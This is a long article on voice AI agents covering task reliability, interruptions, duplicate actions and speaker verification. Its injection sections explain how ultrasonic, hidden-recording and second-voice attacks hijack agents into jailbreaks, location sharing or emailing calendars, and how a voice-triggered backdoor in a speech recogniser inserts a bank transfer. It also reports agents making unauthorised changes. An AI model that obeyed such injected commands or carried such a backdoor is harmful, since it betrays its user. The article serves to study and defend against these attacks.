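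GPT-5 completed 85% of these tasks in text. Voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31% to 51% with clear American speech, and 26% to 38% when Ray and colleagues added noise, varied accents and interruptions. This comparison overstates how much speech alone reduces performance, because GPT-5 is a different model from those in the voice agents and could reason at length before answering. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason in this way, completed 54%, only three percentage points more than the best voice agent with clear speech.

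Ray and colleagues examined tasks that text models could do but most voice agents failed even with clear speech. Of the 34 failures they blamed on the agent, 13 were logic errors and 10 were transcription errors. The transcription errors were especially damaging because they often came at the start of the call, when an agent that couldn't get the caller's name or email address right couldn't open the account.

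Tests that use the same model for text and speech give a better measure of how speech affects reliability. *SpeechGym* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran one model on the same tasks in both forms. The model used a misheard or misread detail in 32% of spoken attempts and 2% of typed ones. In these cases, it typically chose the right tool but entered a wrong digit or letter. The share of attempts with tool errors rose from 26% with text to 42% with speech.

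Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Text to Voice*, found a much smaller gap. They converted 313 written examples into synthetic speech and compared each model's tool calls for the spoken and typed versions. Speech lowered the scores by 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points, mostly because the models misunderstood names, numbers or other details. The examples used conversations that were already written, so an early mistake couldn't affect later turns as it can in a live call.

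In *Talk2Agent*, the drop in success from typed to spoken instructions depended on the speech recogniser. An agent completed 62% of desktop tasks from typed instructions and 55% to 59% when people spoke them. On command-line tasks, where the speech was synthetic, success fell from 41% with the original text to 24% with one recogniser, while another matched the typed result. The evidence doesn't support a single figure for the drop, which is small when the details are easy to recognise and large when the task depends on an exact name or code.

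A newer model's success rate can differ widely between tests. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* gives later *τ-Voice* scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, including 52.1% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 and 39.8% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2. On the firm's *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, however, GPT-Realtime-2 has a task success rate of 89.8%. Easier tasks or more lenient scoring could explain the difference, so a success rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test.

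*Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) reviewed 91 evaluations and found that only 13 checked the actions taken or the resulting data. Weaker measures can make a system look better than it is. In one example from the paper, a model scored 82.5% for choosing the right tools but got the whole call right only 33% of the time.

Few tests of task completion use recordings of real people. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does, using speech with hesitations and self-corrections and tasks that need several tool calls. The best of six systems completed 60% of the tasks. Training can raise such scores. When Fan and colleagues rewarded their model for each successful tool call, its *τ-Voice* score rose from 24% to 53%, and the share of tasks with unauthorised changes fell from 23% to 10%.

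### Acting before the sentence is over

When a system mistakes a pause for the end of a request, the harm depends on what the user has said so far. After "move my meeting with Anna to", the agent may ask for the missing day. "Cancel my meetings", followed by a pause and then "after four", is more dangerous because the first part is a valid command on its own.

In the *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* tests, a cascaded system always took its turn but was the slowest to respond, at 10.12 seconds. Gemini Live 3.1 responded in 4.25 seconds but took its turn only 78% of the time.

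An agent must also ignore sounds that aren't requests. In *τ-Voice*, OpenAI's agent ignored only 6% of coughs, murmurs such as "mm-hmm" and remarks to other people, while xAI's ignored 57%. An agent that reacts to all such sounds is a poor fit for earbuds worn around other people. However, xAI's agent interrupted callers more often, 84 times per 100 turns compared with 14 for OpenAI's.

A voice agent can seem quick without acting early if it separates talking from tool use. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) describes a system that fills pauses with phrases such as "Okay, I am here" while it continues to listen. It has usually heard the whole request by the time it makes a tool call. However, the user has to tolerate interruptions, and a simpler system that waited for its turn still did better on some measures because it made no premature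 calls.

Other designs start tool calls while the user is still speaking. This is reasonable for looking something up, since the software can discard the result if the rest of the sentence changes the request. It is riskier for sending an email, which can't be reliably recalled. *RASSG* (2026), which proposes a method for deciding when to cancel early calls, describes an earlier system that holds back sensitive actions until the user confirms them.

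### Interruptions and corrections

Suppose the user says "email the report to Anna" and, while the agent is replying, adds "no wait, to Tom". The agent should stop talking, cancel the pending email and prepare a new one with Tom's address. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between recovering the conversation, stopping the speech and cancelling the action. An agent can fall silent at once, say "sure, Tom", and still send the email to Anna because the correction never reached the software that sends the email.

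Lin and colleagues found that self-corrections were among the most consistent causes of failure across their six systems. Part of the difficulty is that similar interruptions can require opposite responses. *IHBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from interruptions, distinguishes "mm-hm", after which the agent should continue exactly where it left off, from "use my work email instead", which changes the task. Yet many evaluations only measure whether the agent stopped or resumed speaking. Negi and colleagues audited three published reports on voice systems and found that none included a check of the task's state after an interruption.

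A safer design keeps a separate record of each task. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a system in which a task moves from queued to running and then to completed, failed or cancelled. Interrupting the speech stops only the current reply. To cancel the task, the system must send an explicit instruction to the software doing the work and receive confirmation. This lets someone talk over a long answer without accidentally cancelling the task. But if the user just says "stop", the system has to decide whether they meant the speech or the task. The cautious choice is to pause any irreversible action as well, though a user who only wanted quiet then has to say one more sentence to resume it.

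An interruption can also make the user miss the result. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), which tests agents that report on work while talking, Gemini resumed its report after 90% of pauses but had an information omission rate of 43%. A user who doesn't hear that an email was sent may ask the agent to send it again.

### When the answer doesn't come back

The same thing can happen without an interruption if a connection fails. Suppose a user orders a taxi through an agent. The phone sends the request and the taxi company books a car, but the phone loses its signal before the answer arrives. After a set time, the phone stops waiting and reports a problem. The user asks again, and a second taxi sets out. In a home-made system like Vinkenroye's, asking again runs the shortcut a second time.

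A timeout means only that the phone received no answer in time. The request may never have reached the company, the company may still be working on it, or the car may already be on its way. Sending the request again is right in the first case but creates a duplicate in the other two, unless the company recognises it as a repeat.

The agent itself may retry without being asked. Fan and colleagues found that their model got stuck repeating an identical failed call in 29% of spoken attempts, compared with 18% of typed ones. Those calls had returned errors and changed nothing, but an agent that repeats calls this way could do more damage if a call succeeded and only the reply was lost.

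A time limit on the iPhone can cause this problem. According to Apple's developer documentation page *LongRunningIntent*, iOS traditionally gives a background task up to 30 seconds to finish. The limit applies to actions that apps offer to Siri and Shortcuts through App Intents, but Macs don't have it. In Apple's *Handling Long-Running Background Actions and Network Sync in App Intents*, an engineer says Siri may also limit how long it waits for a result.

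If a taxi company takes 28 seconds to book a car and its confirmation takes another three seconds to arrive, iOS can end the app's task before the confirmation reaches the phone. The car is still booked, because iOS limits only how long the app may run on the phone and doesn't cancel anything on the company's server.

iOS 27 lets developers extend the time with an interface called LongRunningIntent. The app must report its progress regularly, or the system can withdraw the extra time and end the task. The phone displays that progress on the Lock Screen, which helps someone who is looking at it but not someone who made the request through earbuds with the phone in a bag. A developer's guide, *App Intents in iOS 27*, notes that Apple gives no fixed maximum for the extended time.

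Apple's engineer recommends combining this with CancellableIntent, which gives the app the reason the task ended (a timeout, the user or an unknown cause). The app then has a short time to save its progress and reverse any half-finished change on a server. This works well for copying files or updating a database, but it can't undo a message that someone has already read. If the phone has lost its connection, the app may also be unable to reach the server.

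### How request identifiers make a retry harmless

Some actions are safe to repeat. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees twice has the same effect as doing it once, but raising it by two degrees twice raises it by four. Developers can make payments, messages and orders safe to repeat by using a request identifier, a long random code that stands for one intended action.

The software creates a code for each request when the user makes it and sends the same code with every attempt. Before acting, the service checks its records for the code. If the code is new, the service stores it, carries out the action and saves the result. If the code is already there, the service returns the saved result or reports that the work is still under way. A phone that lost the reply to a £20 payment can therefore resend the request and receive the original receipt. If the user wants to send another £20, the new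 request gets a new code and goes through.

The service must store the code in a way that prevents two copies of a request from running at the same time, and keep it for longer than any phone might continue retrying. Developers handle both, and the user notices no delay.

The ordinary software around an agent's language model should create the code. A model that retries may write a slightly different tool call, such as "taxi to the station" instead of "taxi to Central Station", and attach a new code to it. The surrounding software can link both calls to the same task and reuse the code. It can then refuse the second call if the details have changed, because the service might otherwise treat it as a new order.

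Identifiers don't solve the problem when the user repeats the request aloud, because the software receives a new sentence that may be a genuine second order. The agent needs to notice the similar unfinished task and either report its progress or ask whether the user wants another taxi. The task records in *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* support this because follow-up remarks attach to an existing task instead of automatically starting a new one.

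The service that performs the action also has to support identifiers. If the taxi company doesn't, the agent should look for an existing booking before it tries again. That check can miss an order that is still being processed, so if the result remains unclear, asking the user is safer than ordering another car.

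## Commands injected through sound

In audio injection, an attacker chooses the action, whereas a misheard name or a repeated order harms the user by chance. The simplest form needs no technical skill. In January 2017, a television presenter set off orders on Echo speakers in some viewers' homes by repeating a child's spoken order for a dollhouse.

A user who hears a command like that can cancel it, so researchers have studied commands that reach an agent without the user noticing or understanding them. An attacker can carry the command on ultrasound, hide it in a recording that the user gives to the agent, or play it while the user is talking. These approaches need different kinds of access to the victim, and their published success rates come from very different tests.

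### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

Ultrasound is sound above about 20 kHz, or 20,000 vibrations a second, which people can't hear. A phone doesn't need it to record speech, so a filter removes it from the electrical signal. But the sound passes through the microphone's membrane and amplifier first, and these don't respond in exact proportion to what arrives. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, describe the response with a standard approximation:

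output = k₁s + k₂s² + k₃s³ + …

Here s is the incoming sound, and the k values depend on the microphone. Only k₁ would be nonzero in a perfect microphone, but real microphones also have a small k₂ that is still large enough to matter.

Suppose an attacker has a recorded command, x(t), and uses it to vary the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone, much as an AM radio station varies the strength of a radio wave. The sound in the room is then:

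s(t) = [1 + m·x(t)] · cos(2πft)

The tone's frequency is f, and m sets how strongly the command varies it. All of this sound lies close to f, so nobody hears it. The k₁s part of the microphone's output also stays close to f, and the filter removes it. The squared part behaves differently. Because cos²θ equals (1 + cos 2θ)/2, it becomes:

k₂s² = (k₂/2) · [1 + 2m·x(t) + m²·x(t)²] · [1 + cos(4πft)]

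The filter also removes everything multiplied by cos(4πft), which lies around twice the ultrasonic frequency. This remains:

k₂/2 + k₂m·x(t) + (k₂m²/2)·x(t)²

The constant k₂/2 makes no sound, and the last term is distortion. The middle term is the command at its original, audible frequencies, so it passes through the filter like ordinary speech, even though nobody in the room could have heard it.

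The squaring also explains why these attacks have a short range. If the ultrasound reaches the microphone at half the strength, the recovered command is a quarter as strong. *Light Commands* (2020), a paper about attacking microphones with lasers, explains that turning up the volume too far makes the attacker's loudspeaker produce the command as audible sound, because the loudspeaker has the same imperfection as the microphone.

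An early version of the attack, DolphinAttack, worked against assistants including Siri, Google Now and Alexa. *DolphinAtack* [sic] (2017) also proposed hardware and software defences. The attack's maximum range was 165 cm according to *Short-Range Audio Channels Security* (2020) and about 175 cm according to *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023). The 2020 survey reports success rates of 30% to 100%, depending on the command.

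Other researchers soon achieved longer ranges. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports high success rates on an Android phone more than three metres away and an Amazon Echo more than two metres away. *Light Commands* reports that later work reached 7.6 metres in open space, where sound leaking from the equipment limited the range. Windows shorten that distance.

### Ultrasound against language models

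The early attacks sent short commands to assistants that recognised little else. A language model can act on long, detailed instructions, but the microphone is more likely to garble part of a longer one. Ling and colleagues measured how microphones distort sound near the upper limit of hearing and corrected for the distortion in advance. Their system, SWhisper, uses ordinary loudspeakers, whereas many earlier attacks required ultrasonic equipment.

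They tested it mainly with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. In the standard test, an iPhone 14 Pro recorded the sound from a metre away, a commercial speech recogniser transcribed it, and the researchers gave the transcript to a model. The commercial model GLM-4-Air failed to refuse in up to 94% of cases and Grok-4 in up to 78%. Two audio-language models, which received the recording directly, failed to refuse in 98% and 58% of cases.

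These rates don't show how often the attack would hijack an agent, because the tests didn't measure tool calls. A command to share a location might succeed more often than a jailbreak, since its harmless wording gives the model no reason to refuse. But it might succeed less often, because the assistant has to be listening at the time and may ask the user before acting. The experiment does show that long, precise instructions can reach a phone's microphone this way.

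Distance and noise made little difference. In tests against Grok-4, the attack's success rate fell from 78% to 76% as the loudspeaker moved from one metre to four, and to 70% when the sound came from the side. With recorded office, park, restaurant or street noise, it stayed between 72% and 78%. The rate was 68% on a Redmi Note 12, lower than on the iPhone.

Ling and colleagues tested whether people could hear the attack by playing 32 adults a background recording with and without the hidden signal, then asking them to match a third clip to one of the two. They were right between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The youngest participant was 21, and high-frequency hearing declines with age, so children or teenagers might still notice the signal.

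One defence is to check the recording for traces of ultrasound. A published method does this by comparing the recovered speech with the high-frequency sound that carried it. The method could work in principle on the Redmi phone, where that sound was still in the recording, but not on the iPhone or a separate microphone, where the built-in filter had removed it. An app developer therefore can't rely on this check. A phone maker could block ultrasound before it reaches the microphone's membrane or add a dedicated detector. Neither would inconvenience users, but either would probably protect only new devices.

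### Recordings that contain a hidden instruction

An attacker doesn't have to be near the microphone if the user gives the agent a recording, such as a voice message to summarize or a meeting to transcribe. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called AudioHijack, which makes small changes to such a recording so that the model does something other than what the user asked.

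The attacker needs the model's weights, the numbers set during training. With these, a program can calculate how a tiny change in the recording affects the words the model is likely to produce. It keeps adjusting the recording until the model starts its response with text the attacker chose, which may be a tool call. The model then continues as if the user had asked for it. To make the changes hard to notice, the program makes them sound like a room's faint echo.

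Chen and colleagues tested 13 audio-language models. They prepared each 15-second recording with 100 user instructions and tested it with 100 others, because a real attacker wouldn't know what the user would say. The average success rate ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on what the attacker wanted the model to do. One older model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to control.

Both the highest and lowest success rates in that range came from the three models that could call tools. Attacks succeeded most often at the simplest goal, triggering an unwanted web search. The hardest goal was to make the model read the user's calendar and then email the entries to the attacker. Mistral AI's Voxtral-Mini carried out this attack only 59% of the time, largely because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email, although nobody had added that question as a defence against altered recordings.

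The attack also worked on commercial services. The researchers took recordings that had already succeeded on their own copies of the models and sent them to versions hosted by Microsoft and Mistral. The recordings caused unauthorised tool calls in 58% of attempts on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and 65% on Voxtral-Mini. They also worked in 41% of attempts on Voxtral-Small, a larger model that the researchers hadn't designed them for. The test left out recordings that had failed on the local copies, so a newly made one would probably succeed less often.

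The attack requires the model's weights, which protects users of closed models to some extent. An attack prepared on one model may work on a closely related one, but Chen and colleagues found that it transfers poorly between model families. But many people who build their own agents use open models, whose weights anyone can download. The paper gives OpenClaw as an example of an agent that can fetch audio automatically from messages and web pages, though the researchers didn't try the attack on it.

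They also sent the altered files directly to the models, with no loudspeaker, room or microphone in between, so the results apply better to voice messages and uploads than to sound played near a user. They judged how noticeable the changes were from acoustic measurements alone, which is weaker evidence than a listening test.

The study did not cover cascaded systems, in which a separate recogniser first transcribes the voice message. There is no obvious reason why audio changes designed for a particular audio-language model would still work on such a system. But an attacker could design changes for the recogniser instead, and an agent can follow an instruction in a transcript just as it can follow one in an email.

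A long recording offers only limited protection. When the researchers altered 15 seconds of a ten-minute clip, the attack succeeded 58% of the time, and altering 30 seconds raised that to 89%. Someone who speaks briefly in a recorded meeting could therefore affect what an agent does when a colleague later asks it for a summary.

Simple defences had little effect. Adding a warning about such attacks to the model's instructions lowered their success rate by less than seven percentage points for most goals. Asking the model to check whether its response matched the user's request caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of clean recordings.

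A more successful detector measured how much weight the model gave to the recording compared with the user's instruction. It caught 93% of altered recordings, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the attackers adjusted their method to avoid detection, it caught only 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points. The user would notice little or no difference, but running this check requires access to the model's internals.

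### A second voice during the request

In the third approach, the attacker plays a command from a nearby loudspeaker while the user is talking to the agent. This requires neither the model's weights nor a file, and because the agent is already listening, the attacker doesn't have to trigger the wake word.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, built AudioAgentSecurity, a benchmark for commands injected through sound. They started with 200 pairs of instructions, each containing a harmless request from a user and a malicious one from an attacker. They converted these into synthetic speech and disguised the malicious one in ten ways, which produced 2,160 attack samples covering eight kinds of task. The attacker's instructions opened with phrases that resembled a system notice, to make the model treat them as an update to its task.

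Eleven models received the overlapping speech in a sandbox, a closed environment with simulated tools. An attack counted as a success if the model followed the attacker's instruction instead of the user's. The success rate averaged 49% across the models and ranged from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69% for Gemini 3 Pro. Another language model helped judge the results, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may have introduced some bias. They also point out that a real product might not carry out the same actions, for instance because it asks for permission first.

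Success depended heavily on how the command was disguised. Ultrasound in the style of DolphinAttack worked 82% of the time, commands in a foreign language 72%, and whispered commands 6%. The foreign-language attack is perhaps the most worrying for everyday use, because it requires no special equipment. The user may hear a voice in the background but has no reason to think it is giving their phone a command.

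The attacks also usually disrupted the user's own request. The models completed 76% of requests without an attack, but only 25% during one. The user would often get a strange answer or none, which could serve as a warning. But voice agents often misunderstand people anyway, so the user may just repeat the request.

The attack worked about as well or slightly better when the attacker's speech covered more of the user's, so the attacker didn't need to time it carefully. The user's request failed more often with more overlap.

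### Why better hearing can make a model easier to hijack

In the sandbox tests, models that completed more ordinary requests also tended to follow the attacker more often. Gemini 3 Pro completed 93% of ordinary requests and had the highest attack success rate, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite completed 42% and had the lowest. The correlation between the two rates, calculated from the published averages for all eleven models, is about 0.79.

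A likely explanation is that a model uses the same ability to understand a quiet or distorted sentence in a noisy street and to pick out a command that an attacker has disguised as noise. A weaker model misses the attacker's command, but it also misses many of its user's requests. Its low attack success rate therefore reflects limited ability more than good security, as Liu and colleagues also conclude.

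Qwen3-Omni-Flash is an important exception to this pattern. It completed 93.5% of ordinary requests, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro, but followed the attacker's commands in only 45% of cases. A model can therefore process audio well without being unusually easy to hijack. The study doesn't show why this model differed, and eleven models from a handful of developers are too few to settle the question. Still, developers shouldn't expect better audio processing to make a model more resistant to attacks.

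### Tests with a real phone

Sound weakens as it travels through a room, so Liu and colleagues also played the attacks through the air. With the loudspeaker half a metre away and pointing at the device, the average success rate was 69%. It fell to 28% when the sound came from the side. Ultrasound weakened most with distance. Foreign-language commands held up better, succeeding in 10 of 12 trials between two and five metres, though 12 trials are too few for a reliable rate.

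The researchers then recruited 20 volunteers from their laboratory to use a Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone with a built-in agent. The volunteers asked the agent to check the weather and plan a travel route. The researchers played a hidden command during the request, without telling the volunteers when it would come or what form it would take. Each volunteer took part in 30 trials.

The phone carried out roughly 60% of the inaudible commands, and few volunteers noticed anything. Commands disguised as short bursts of noise also worked well, but many people heard them. When the commands were in an unfamiliar dialect, volunteers often noticed a voice but didn't understand what was said. In one demonstration, the phone shared its owner's live location and texted the attacker the link.

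This test is the strongest evidence that audio injection can work on a finished product, because it covered the sound's path through the air, the microphone, the agent and the resulting action. However, the test was small and used only one model of phone, and the volunteers were all between 20 and 40 years old. The ultrasonic attacks also needed laboratory equipment that would be hard to hide in a café. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the Doubao and Qwen teams before publication, but they don't claim that either team has fixed the problem.

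### Separating the voices

The same researchers built a defence that checks the sound before the agent receives it. Software splits the recording into two tracks, the main voice and any other sound it finds. If the second track is loud enough to matter, the software compares the two voices. If they seem to belong to different people, it transcribes the second track and checks it for meaningful speech, as opposed to a laugh or a murmur. It blocks the input only if all three checks point to an attack. The user doesn't have to enrol a voice beforehand.

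The table gives average success rates for seven of the ten disguises. The descriptions of what a user would notice are based on the type of sound.

| Disguise | What the user may notice | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, as in DolphinAttack | Nothing | 82% | 34% |
| Other very high frequencies | Little or nothing | 71% | 2% |
| Short pulses | Odd noises | 76% | 25% |
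| Foreign language | A voice they can't understand | 72% | 29% |
| Dialect | A voice that is hard to follow | 56% | 19% |
| Noise-like sound | Background noise | 49% | 6% |
| Altered speed | An unnatural voice | 42% | 20% |

The defence cut the average success rate of attacks across all ten disguises from 49% to about 14%, but one in three ultrasound attacks still succeeded. In a comparison on one model, it also worked better than adding protective instructions to the prompt. Such instructions come too late because the two voices have already merged into a single sound when they reach the model.

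How often the defence blocks harmless requests depends on where the user is. Liu and colleagues mixed 200 harmless requests with recorded noise from each of six places. The defence wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of them with noise from a station, traffic, a bus or a park, but 14% with noise from a cafeteria and 35% with noise from a small meeting room where several people were talking. It can detect that a second person is speaking but not whether that person is addressing the phone.

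An agent could ask "Did you say that?" instead of refusing. Someone who made 30 requests a day would hear about four unnecessary questions in that cafeteria and about ten in the meeting room. The agent could reduce the annoyance by asking only before risky actions, such as sharing a location, and answering questions about the weather without checking.

An attacker can also try to defeat the voice comparison by playing a recording or clone of the user's voice. The study didn't measure how much delay or battery drain the three checks would add on a phone.

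### Detectors that listen for malicious requests

Another kind of defence judges whether speech sounds like an attack, regardless of who is speaking. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector from the company Emvo. It classifies a recording as safe or malicious from Whisper's internal representation of the audio, while Whisper transcribes the recording in parallel.

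On 947 English test clips, the detector missed 7 of the 300 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 1 of the 647 safe ones. It took 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics card and 250 to 300 milliseconds on a laptop processor. Users would hardly notice that delay in an agent that already takes several seconds to reply.

The test was easier than everyday use, however. Voice actors recorded the clips in a studio, and Ranjan and colleagues say they haven't established how well the detector copes with real noise, phone compression or different accents. Four of the seven attacks it missed had significant background noise. The one safe clip it flagged had a non-native accent and two people talking at once, both of which could occur in an ordinary café conversation.

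Even the measured false-alarm rate of 0.15% could be a nuisance, because most people are rarely attacked. If one request in 10,000 were malicious, the detector would raise about 15 false alarms for every real attack it caught. The test produced only one false alarm, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

The larger problem is that many harmful commands sound innocent. The malicious clips included demands for passwords and orders to ignore earlier instructions, which few ordinary users would say, but "Send my location to this number" is malicious only if someone other than the user says it. Checking for suspicious wording can therefore catch crude attacks, but it doesn't replace checking where the speech came from.

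### A speech model that betrays one person

All the attacks so far require the attacker to supply a sound. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, removed that requirement by planting a backdoor, or hidden behaviour, in the speech model itself. One particular person's ordinary voice triggers the backdoor, and the model works normally for almost everyone else.

The attacker trains an existing speech model further, first to distinguish between speakers and then to add an instruction whenever the chosen person talks. The researchers used the actor Judi Dench as their example. Two minutes of her real speech, plus synthetic speech in her voice, were enough. They tested the model on recordings of her that weren't used in training.

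The added instruction was to make a $5,000 bank transfer. A tampered version of Whisper inserted it into 93% of transcripts of Dench and 1.7% of transcripts of other speakers. A tampered version of Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, an audio-language model, inserted it into 77% and 3.3%, respectively. The researchers then gave transcripts containing the instruction to agents based on GPT-4o and three Claude models in a simulated bank. The agents made the transfer in 48% to 95% of cases, depending on the combination of models.

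Those percentages count only transcripts that already contained the instruction. Multiplying the rates for the two steps gives a rough overall rate of 38% to 77% of the target's recordings. An attacker wouldn't need a rate that high, since one transfer is enough, and a backdoor that acts rarely is harder to discover.

The agents in this experiment never received any audio, and the request for a transfer appeared to come from the user. An agent's resistance to audio injection doesn't help if a compromised recogniser writes the request. Comparing the voices in the recording wouldn't help either, since the only voice is the user's.

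The inserted sentence still appears in the transcript, so someone who reads the text before the agent acts could spot it. But nobody reads the transcript while using earbuds with the phone in a pocket. If the agent repeated the amount and recipient aloud before a payment, the user would hear the change without needing a screen. This would add a few seconds.

The attack only works if the victim uses a tampered model, so it puts people who download modified recognisers at more risk than people who use Apple's dictation. Modified versions can improve on the original, as with retrained copies of Whisper that invent fewer words during silence. A user who downloads only the original publisher's files avoids most of the risk but gives up those improvements.

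Additional training on clean recordings can remove the backdoor. Krčo and colleagues tried this on models that replaced a target's words with a fixed phrase. In Whisper, it reduced the backdoor's success rate to 2.3% or less, even when the clean recordings didn't include the target. It worked less well in Qwen. One set of clean recordings lowered the average success rate only from about 46% to 32%, and for one of the two speakers tested, the backdoor disappeared only when the training included her voice. An agent's owner can't easily do this training, but a company that distributes a speech model could.

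### What earbuds change

None of these 2026 experiments used earbuds, so the effect of earbuds has to be inferred. An earbud's microphone is close to the wearer's mouth, which should make it harder for a second voice to compete. In open air, sound pressure halves when the distance from the source doubles. If an earbud's microphone is 15 cm from the mouth and a phone is 45 cm away, the wearer's voice reaches the earbud at about three times the sound pressure. A loudspeaker across the room reaches both at about the same strength, so an attacker targeting the earbud would need to produce three times the sound pressure to keep the same balance between the voices.

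Ultrasound reduces this advantage. Because the microphone squares the incoming sound, an attacker can triple the strength of the recovered command with only about 1.7 times the ultrasonic pressure. The microphone's closeness to the mouth also offers no protection when the wearer is silent and the agent is still listening.

People often use earbuds while their phone is in a bag or pocket, where fabric muffles its microphone. The earbuds' microphones remain exposed, so an attacker may be able to reach an agent through them when the phone's microphone would not pick up the commands. But the wearer's head keeps moving and sometimes blocks the sound, and the phone tests suggest that attacks from the side work less often.

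Noise filtering could help against ordinary voices. Many earbuds combine several microphones to favour the wearer's speech and suppress sound from other directions, which should weaken a foreign-language command spoken at the next table. An ultrasonic command is a harder case because it becomes speech only inside the microphone. The filter might then remove it or treat it as the wearer's voice. The result probably depends on the design and can only be determined by testing.

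An altered voice message bypasses the earbuds' microphones because it goes to the agent as a file, so microphone position and noise filtering make no difference. A tampered speech recogniser does receive sound from the earbuds, so the quality of the connection might affect the attack. When Krčo and colleagues limited recordings to the frequencies of a telephone call, the success rate of a backdoor in Whisper fell from 90% to 53%, though the results varied widely between training runs. Some Bluetooth connections limit the voice in a similar way, but a drop of that size is not enough to protect users.

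The models in these tests are also older than the ones people can use now. The newest model Liu and colleagues attacked was Gemini 3 Pro, and none of the studies covers GPT-Realtime-2 or Gemini Live 3.1. Newer models may resist a second voice better, or they may be easier to hijack because they pick up sound better. Liu and colleagues plan to release a version of their benchmark without the material that would make misuse easy, which others could use to test current models and play the attacks to a pair of earbuds.

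## How the agent decides that a request comes from its owner

After an agent understands a request, it still has to decide whether the request came from its owner. It can check the speaker's voice, which earbuds sent the sound, whether the phone is unlocked, or a secret code sent with the request. Each check provides evidence of something different, and an attacker who can fake one often doesn't need to fake the others.

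### What a voice match measures

Speaker verification means checking whether a voice matches an enrolled person. The owner first records a few phrases. A neural network turns each recording into an embedding, typically a list of a few hundred numbers that describes the voice and largely ignores the words. The network has learned to give similar lists to recordings of one person and different lists to recordings of different people. The software averages the owner's embeddings into a profile, p. When a request arrives, it computes a new embedding, r, and compares the two, often with this formula:

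similarity = (p · r) / (|p| × |r|)

The top of the formula multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and dividing by the bottom cancels out their overall size. The similarity is usually close to 1 for two recordings of the same voice and lower for recordings of two different people. The software accepts the speaker if the similarity reaches a threshold.

A false accept lets in somebody else, and a false reject turns away the owner. Engineers measure false accepts as a share of impostors' attempts and false rejects as a share of the owner's. As with wake words, a higher threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two shares are equal, and researchers use it to compare systems with a single number.

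At an equal error rate of 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, an owner who makes 30 requests a day would have to repeat about four a week. Strangers would get in on 2% of attempts, and 20 independent attempts would give a 33% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98²⁰). But one person's attempts aren't independent. Most strangers would probably fail all 20 times, while a sister with a similar voice might get in on most of them.

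The equal error rate also gives both mistakes equal weight, which suits few agents. Refusing to tell the owner the weather is a nuisance, but sending money at a stranger's request is much worse. A designer can set a low threshold for harmless questions and a high one for payments, so the owner mainly has to repeat high-stakes requests.

If a phone's speaker verification checks only the wake phrase, someone else can speak the request that follows. In a home-made system like Vinkenroye's, the server receives text, so it can't check the speaker's voice.

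### Recordings and clones

In a typical test of speaker verification, the impostors are other people speaking normally. The resulting error rate doesn't show how the system would handle a recording of the owner or a cloned voice (synthetic speech that imitates a particular person). A system with an excellent equal error rate against strangers could still accept most clones. Developers of cloning software often judge it by comparing embeddings of the clone with embeddings of the real voice. Verifiers make nearly the same comparison, so verification tends to get harder as cloning improves.

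In the backdoor experiment with Judi Dench's voice, the models learned to recognise her partly from synthetic speech. A verifier may well confuse synthetic speech with a real person's voice, then, although the experiment didn't test this directly.

A developer can add a detector that looks for traces of a loudspeaker or of speech synthesis. It will need regular retraining as cloning software improves, and noise or Bluetooth compression may hide the traces. The agent could also ask the person talking to repeat a few random words. This stops someone from replaying an old recording, but not from using software that can say any sentence in the owner's voice, and it adds an exchange to each request.

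### What Apple and Google let a voice do

In 2015, Google introduced an option for Android users to unlock their phones by voice. It warned that a PIN was more secure and that someone with a similar voice or a recording could get in, according to Biometric Update's *Google adds voice recognition unlock feature to Android app*. Google later replaced voice unlocking, starting with the Pixel 3, 9to5Google reported. Android Authority noted that this made phones less convenient, because people then had to unlock them even for a command such as "play music".

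On smart speakers and displays, Google uses voice recognition to decide whose information to give. Google's *Turn on voice recognition with Voice Match* explains that a device treats anyone whose voice it doesn't recognise as a guest and withholds personal results. If nobody has turned on Voice Match and the person who set up the device allows personal results, anyone can get them. A July 2024 version of Google's help text warned that someone with a voice similar to the owner's might be able to send an email or view the calendar. The April 2026 version omits the warning but describes no new protection against imitation.

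Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini* describes a similar function for up to six people. Anyone who turns on Personal Requests can use the speaker to send and read messages, make calls and run shortcuts on their iPhone. A voice match could therefore start a shortcut that connects to an agent. Some requests also require authentication on the iPhone, but Apple doesn't list which ones.

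Siri may also ask who is speaking, and the person can answer with a name or correct a wrong guess. This works well for choosing between a family's playlists, but it would do little to stop someone willing to lie. Apple does not claim that voice recognition on HomePod withstands recordings or imitation, and neither company's help page gives an error rate.

### Checks inside the ear

Earbuds, unlike a phone on a table, can detect the vibrations that travel through the wearer's skull and jaw into the ear canal when they speak. An inward-facing microphone or a motion sensor can pick up these vibrations, and software can check whether they match the speech at the outer microphone. A loudspeaker playing a perfect clone of the wearer's voice should fail this bone-conduction check, because it doesn't make the wearer's jaw vibrate.

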